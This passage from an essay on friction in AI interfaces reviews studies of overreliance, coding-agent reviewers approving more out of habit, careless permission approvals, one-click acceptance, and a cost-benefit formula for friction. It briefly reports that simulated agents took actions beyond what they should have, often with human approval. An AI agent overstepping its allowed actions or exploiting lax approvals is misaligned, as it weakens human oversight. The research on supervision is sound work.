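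Participants quickly adapted, sometimes in ways that kept them involved in the work. For example, when replies were limited to one sentence, one person asked separately for a thesis, a claim, an explanation, evidence and examples, then had to put the pieces together. Others asked for shorter replies that they could read before the text disappeared, and one person gave up on the chatbot and wrote the piece alone.

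Other adaptations defeated the purpose of the friction. One participant padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the minimum length, even though the researchers had added a check for repetition. Another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. Longer prompts also allowed longer replies, which made padding more useful. Another participant thought supplying 100 words to get 50 was "not a good trade-off".

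Participants used these workarounds in sessions of about an hour, while researchers recorded the screen. People at work would have more time to discover workarounds and more reason to use them. Friction is easiest to bypass when people can complete the required action without doing the intended thinking. For instance, if a lease tool asked a tenant to type the number of the relevant clause, and the summary already included that number, the tenant could copy it without opening the lease.

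Chen and Gero suggest designing friction that users can choose to turn on, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, which helps people work through problems step by step. People have little reason to get around a feature they chose. But optional friction is better suited to students who want to learn than to a tenant who believes a chatbot's answer about the notice period and sees no need to check it.

### Do people learn to click through?

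The best evidence on longer use comes from coding agents, AI tools that write code, change files and run commands. Programmers often have to approve this work, so researchers can look for changes in how they approve it. Programmers can check the finished code and also decide whether to allow each action while the agent is working.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked finished code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, ranked by the reviewer's experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

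The increase depended on how many reviews a person had done, not on the date, and the changes did not get smaller. Over roughly the same period, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues therefore think that reviewers came to check the agents' work less carefully out of habit, and were not merely adjusting to good results.

That is possible, but the decline in comments is weaker evidence than it may seem. Reviewers often comment because they want something changed, so if the code improved, they would approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. At the start of the period, they approved agents' code less often than people's code, so part of the increase in approvals could be a decline in underreliance. To settle the question,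 researchers would have to plant known faults in some of the code and see whether experienced reviewers missed more of them.

Approving an agent's actions is a different check from reviewing its code, because some of the harm an agent can do never appears in the code. For example, it might run a command that deletes data or read a file that contains passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative, and some of those actions may have been harmless. Even so, developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review actions with the same care.

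Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than developers who did not. One possible reason is that people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also face more approval requests.

Users can pay less attention to each request without supervising less. Wu and colleagues cite usage records from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may have stopped answering routine prompts and started watching for trouble. That strategy is sensible if they can recognize bad actions in time, but the records don't show how many they missed.

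People also approve requests carelessly in tools other than coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people paid limited attention to permission requests on Android phones. It also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done were ones that people had explicitly approved when prompted.

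In Yan's experiment, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of these excessive actions than either having participants approve each action or having an AI model review it. This may be because people find it hard to predict what an agent will try to do.

Some tools instead learn from past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue. A tool that made this mistake would remove a check because people had stopped paying attention to it. Google PAIR's advice to automate more when trust is high carries a similar risk.

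Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to review and showing clearly whether an action can be undone. In a survey by Wu and colleagues on what would make developers grant agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are limited in what they can do, easy to observe or reversible. Limits and reversibility reduce the damage even when a person approves an action without reading it. They would help the tenant less, because a chatbot can easily revise a letter but can't take it back once the landlord has received it.

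## Do usability goals favor accepting AI output?

ISO's definition of usability does not favor accepting wrong output. But product teams often judge usability by speed and satisfaction, and both can improve when users accept whatever the AI offers. Friction can counteract this, but it also takes time and leads people to reject some good advice. A short formula shows when its benefits are likely to outweigh these drawbacks.

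### What usability tests count

Some designers criticize their own profession for encouraging overreliance. In *Rethinking Cognitive Friction* (2024), Podesta, a designer at IBM, argues that design practice still aims to maximize productivity, efficiency and mental ease, and that these goals encourage people to accept AI output quickly and uncritically. On this view, a good AI product may sometimes need to make people think harder.

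The argument depends largely on the time a tool saves being easier for a team to see than the harm its mistakes cause. Suppose the lease tool saves a tenant half an hour of reading but gets the notice period wrong. The team can measure the time saved in its first usability test, but it will probably never hear about the mistake, which costs the tenant a month's rent much later.

Older research suggests that usability tests often miss errors. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, analyzed raw data from 73 studies published between 2003 and 2005. About three quarters of the studies measured how long tasks took, about half measured error rates, and only 36 covered all three of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was 0.164, so one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other.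 Six studies also asked people how well they had done, and the answers were not significantly related to their actual results.

Hornbæk and Law also separated mistakes made during a task, such as clicking the wrong link, from mistakes in the finished work. People who made fewer mistakes during the task tended to finish sooner (a correlation of 0.441), probably because each mistake took time to undo. For mistakes in the finished work, the correlation was only 0.155. Accepting a wrong AI answer puts a mistake in the finished work and takes almost no time. The fastest users of AI products could even be the least accurate, because checking slows people down.

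In these older studies, satisfaction still gave some indication of performance, with error rates of about 13% for the interfaces people preferred and 18% for the others. With AI products, ratings have sometimes been misleading. In the meal experiments, people gave higher trust ratings to the explanations that led them to accept more errors, and they found forcing functions more complex than immediate suggestions.

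Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, make a much stronger version of the argument. They describe "zero-friction" design as a commercial dogma that exploits people's tendency to avoid mental effort. They ran an automated classifier on 1,223 papers about AI and human-computer interaction. It put 67.3% of the papers from early 2026 in a category for reducing effort and increasing efficiency, and 13.1% in a category for protecting human judgment. This is some evidence of what researchers care about, but a paper on reducing effort may well describe an easier way to check an answer. Xu and colleagues concede that low effort is a sensible goal when people are looking up information and little is at stake.

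### One-click acceptance

AI writing tools often list many suggested changes and offer to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, but to accept only the good suggestions, users have to judge and click on each one. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people accept fewer bad suggestions when they have to decide on each one.

Students in an American data science course wrote short proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions. By design, four of the eight were flawed. They recommended an invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant source of data, a mistaken interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

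| What students had to do | Accepted all eight | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose all, none or some (62 students) | 32% | n/a | n/a |
| Accept or reject each one (65 students) | 31% | 65% | 81% |
| Accept or reject each one and write a reason (64 students) | 16% | 41% | 86% |

(The first version had a technical fault that affected students who chose "some", so the researchers did not analyze which suggestions they accepted.)

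Requiring separate decisions hardly changed how many students accepted everything. Students can still click "accept" eight times without reading. The groups were small, so the true difference could be as large as about 15 percentage points in either direction, but the result counts against the idea that the single button is the main problem.

Requiring students to write reasons reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 points and did not measurably reduce their acceptance of sound ones. This fits the account in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Students had to justify accepting a suggestion as well as rejecting it, so accepting one blindly no longer saved as much effort. Tao and colleagues conclude that adding steps to an interface does not by itself make people deliberate more. They also acknowledge that the effect could come partly from the extra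 time, or from students taking the request for reasons as a hint that some suggestions were bad.

Students who accepted everything were also the quickest. In the group without written reasons, their median time for all eight decisions was 53 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for the others. They would appear to be the most efficient users in a usability test that measured only time.

The written reasons also show that people can reject a bad suggestion without understanding what is wrong with it. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned a factual problem. If the AI had invented a theory that supported their argument, more students might have accepted it.

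### Removing the "accept" button

In a series of workshops on human oversight, some participants removed the "accept" button from an AI grading tool to stop themselves from regrading every test. This change makes it even easier to accept the AI's output.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) worked with four groups of three people with grading experience in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had given to 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

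The groups then made paper models of a better interface. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test. Their models had one button to finish the whole task and kept a "change grading" button. The AI's grade for a test would therefore stand without a click unless someone changed it, even if nobody had looked at it.

Some participants also felt that the option to change grades directly tempted them to take over the grading, so they removed it. One group proposed asking the AI to regrade a test instead. Removing direct changes is close to the opposite of Microsoft's advice to support efficient correction.

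Whether these designs let more errors through depends on how graders use the time they save. In 20 minutes, they could read all 82 answers for 15 seconds each or 20 answers for a minute each. Reading only 20 may well catch more errors if they choose the right ones. All four groups added ways to sort or group the tests, for example by the AI's confidence, or to find borderline grades and unusual answers.

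Each way of choosing which tests to check has a weakness. Sorting by confidence directs attention away from mistakes the AI makes confidently. A grader who looks only for students who failed unfairly will miss mistakes in students' favor. One participant preferred to look for unfair fails, partly because lowering grades felt wrong. Participants also discussed checking the easiest or most enjoyable tests first, but those tests are unlikely to contain most of the errors.

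Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues took their responsibility to students seriously and still wanted to check fewer tests, which suggests that the demand for low effort does not come only from companies. They had a good reason, since a tired grader with 15 seconds per answer is unlikely to notice much. Faas and colleagues did not count how many wrong grades participants caught, so the workshops can't show which design is safest.

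### When AI help is withdrawn

A usability test usually ends when the participant finishes the task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after people finish tasks with AI help. Across three experiments with 1,222 participants in total, they gave some people an AI assistant and then took it away.

In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems. The AI group could ask GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

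The second experiment added an unaided pretest, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admission test. These were the results on the last three problems, after the researchers had excluded some participants:

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
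| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. People did better while they had the AI, then worse than the control group after it was taken away.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment replaced this rule with an unaided pretest, and the gap in solved problems fell from 16 percentage points to six.

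In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this difference may not mean that an interface should offer hints first. Those who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the control group, who also worked without AI. The people who avoided the AI may have been more skilled or motivated, although the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly.

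Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel more effortful and deprive people of the chance to learn what they can do. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the control group had more practice. The last problems also came immediately after the AI was removed, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

These experiments did not measure overreliance, because the AI's answers were right and accepting them was appropriate reliance. A test with planted errors would not have revealed the later drop in performance either. Liu and colleagues want developers to consider more than short-term user satisfaction, but they doubt that interface changes, such as an AI that asks questions, will help more than slightly.

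### Replies from usability

Defenders of usability can object that these are criticisms of bad measurement. Effectiveness is part of usability, so an interface that hides errors has poor usability. Under ISO's standard, usability also means more than "ease-of-use" and matters for reducing the consequences of use errors. Podesta, by contrast, equates user-centered design with designing for usability and efficiency, and describes it mainly in terms of productivity and mental ease.

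The definition of efficiency supports this reply less clearly than it used to. Before 2018, the standard defined efficiency in relation to the accuracy and completeness with which people achieve their goals. The current wording refers only to results, so a team that counts a finished letter as the result could call a tenant efficient for quickly accepting the wrong notice period.

This reply is convincing about the concept of usability, but the definition won't help a team find errors if they test only speed and satisfaction.

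A second reply is that making output easier to check improves usability and reduces overreliance. For example, showing the relevant clause beside the notice period saves the tenant time and makes a mistake easier to notice. Designers should look for improvements like this before they add friction.

Some outputs are hard to check, though, and some people won't check even when it's easy. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, the version that reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions took students more than twice as long. A team could justify the extra time only if it valued the errors prevented.

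The remaining reply is that rejecting good advice also does harm. A tenant who distrusts an AI's correct answer about a notice period may pay a lawyer unnecessarily. To settle the dispute for a particular product, a team has to weigh such losses against the errors that friction prevents.

### When friction pays

Friction pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *B*.

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong (in the earlier accuracy formula, it was the share that are correct). Friction helps people catch an extra share *d* of the wrong outputs, and *L* is the loss from each wrong output they accept. Friction also takes extra time, and *t* is the loss from that time per output. It also leads people to reject an extra share *r* of the correct outputs, and *B* is the loss from each one rejected.

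If *L* and *B* are equal and time is ignored, friction is worthwhile whenever it increases accuracy. Interface B met this condition because it prevented eight mistakes per 100 outputs and caused six. The formula also accounts for time and for any difference in seriousness between the two kinds of mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that friction catches an extra 30% of wrong outputs (*d* = 0.3), each of which would have cost $100. It takes about a minute of the user's time, worth $0.50 at $30 an hour. It also makes people reject an extra 5% of right outputs (*r* = 0.05), at a cost of $20 each.

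| Per output | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from errors caught | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Cost of time | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost of right outputs rejected | $0.90 | $0.99 |
| Net result | +$1.60 | −$1.19 |

With these values, friction is worthwhile if more than about 4.8% of outputs are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, it is worthwhile only when each accepted error costs more than about $497. A wrong notice period could easily cost that much, but a bad song recommendation hardly ever would.

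In the second column, the correct outputs that people reject cost about twice as much as the time the friction takes. Friction that took no time would still lose money, because it would cause $0.99 of harm to prevent $0.30. A team that tries only to make its friction faster may therefore be working on the smaller problem.

The experiments give rough values for some of the terms. In the nutrition experiment, a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. With forcing functions, *d* was 0.16 and *r* seems to have been about 0.05. Even without counting the time, accepting a wrong suggestion would have to be nearly as harmful as rejecting a right one for the friction's benefits to equal its harms.

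The figures for written reasons are better. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, *d* was 0.24 and there was no sign of a positive *r*. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time was 176 seconds longer for those who wrote reasons than for those who did not. That is about 22 seconds per suggestion, or $0.18 at $30 an hour. If *r* is zero, written reasons would pay for themselves when an accepted error costs more than about $8 if 10% of suggestions are wrong, or $76 if 1% are wrong.

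These thresholds are very sensitive to *r*, and the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points. If people rejected just 3% more of the right suggestions, at a cost of $20 each, the threshold when 1% of suggestions are wrong would rise from $76 to about $324. Also, half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, so *d* might be quite different in a product where errors are rare.

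### More accurate models

As models become more accurate, *p* falls and there are fewer errors for friction to catch. Friction still takes people just as much time, and slightly more of the outputs they reject will be right. If nothing else changes, friction that was worthwhile with last year's model may do more harm than good with this year's.

Other things will probably change. People may give a better model more important work, which increases *L*. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% but each error costs $1,000 instead of $100, the gain from friction is still $3.00 per output. People may also lose more when they reject a better model's right answer and use their own.

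The errors that remain may be harder to spot, which lowers *d*. If friction catches only an extra 10% of them, and the error rate is 1%, an accepted error has to cost about $1,490 to justify the friction. Asking a tenant to think again won't help much if the mistake depends on a point of law the tenant has never heard of, but a better check or a second expert might.

A team can also add friction only where errors are likely. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 50 as doubtful, including five of the wrong ones. The error rate among those 50 is 10%, so with the values in the table, adding friction to them gains about $80 in total, while adding it to all 1,000 would lose about $1,190. The other five wrong answers would get no friction, and users might take that as a sign that those answers are safe.

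The formula has no term for how much users trust the product, so it doesn't support Google PAIR's advice to automate more when trust is high.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up time and harm as if they all fell on one person. In the workshops by Faas and colleagues, the grader would spend time checking, but a student would suffer from a wrong grade. A grader who considered only the effects on themselves would never check anything. A company may have even less reason to add friction, because it can easily measure slower work and complaints but seldom sees the harm from errors. ISO's definition of harm includes negative consequences for people other than the user, and a team should count them in *L*.

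Accountability is harder to quantify. One workshop participant thought somebody had to be responsible for the grades and "we can't say it is the AI". A student with a wrong grade may want a person who can explain and change it, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than a human grader. But requiring a grader to approve the grades does not guarantee that the grader can explain them. If finishing the task only takes pressing a button, a grader could become responsible for 82 grades after reading 20 answers.

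The formula also leaves out what people gain from doing the work. In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that effort helps people learn, motivates them and makes their achievements meaningful. They use "friction" more broadly, to mean the difficulty people experience while pursuing a goal. They think AI removes effort that people learn from, as well as the kind of tedious effort that washing machines removed.

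They caution that too much friction can overwhelm people, and they accept that AI's benefits for intellectual work often outweigh the loss. They also expect the balance to differ by career stage. An experienced lawyer who uses AI to summarize leases already knows how to read one, but a trainee who does the same may never learn.

A team could add the value of practice to the left side of the formula. In the example with 1% of outputs wrong, friction would break even if the practice were worth $1.19 per output. That value might be reasonable for the trainee, but it would be too high for a tenant who reads a lease once every few years. The friction would also have to make people practice the skill, which a 30-second wait for an answer may not do.

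Lost skill can eventually make errors harder to catch. Tao and colleagues found that some students recognized the invented theory as false because of what they already knew about learning. If trainees use AI instead of learning to read leases, they may later be unable to spot its mistakes, no matter how long the interface makes them think. Friction would then have a lower *d* by the time they depend on the AI.
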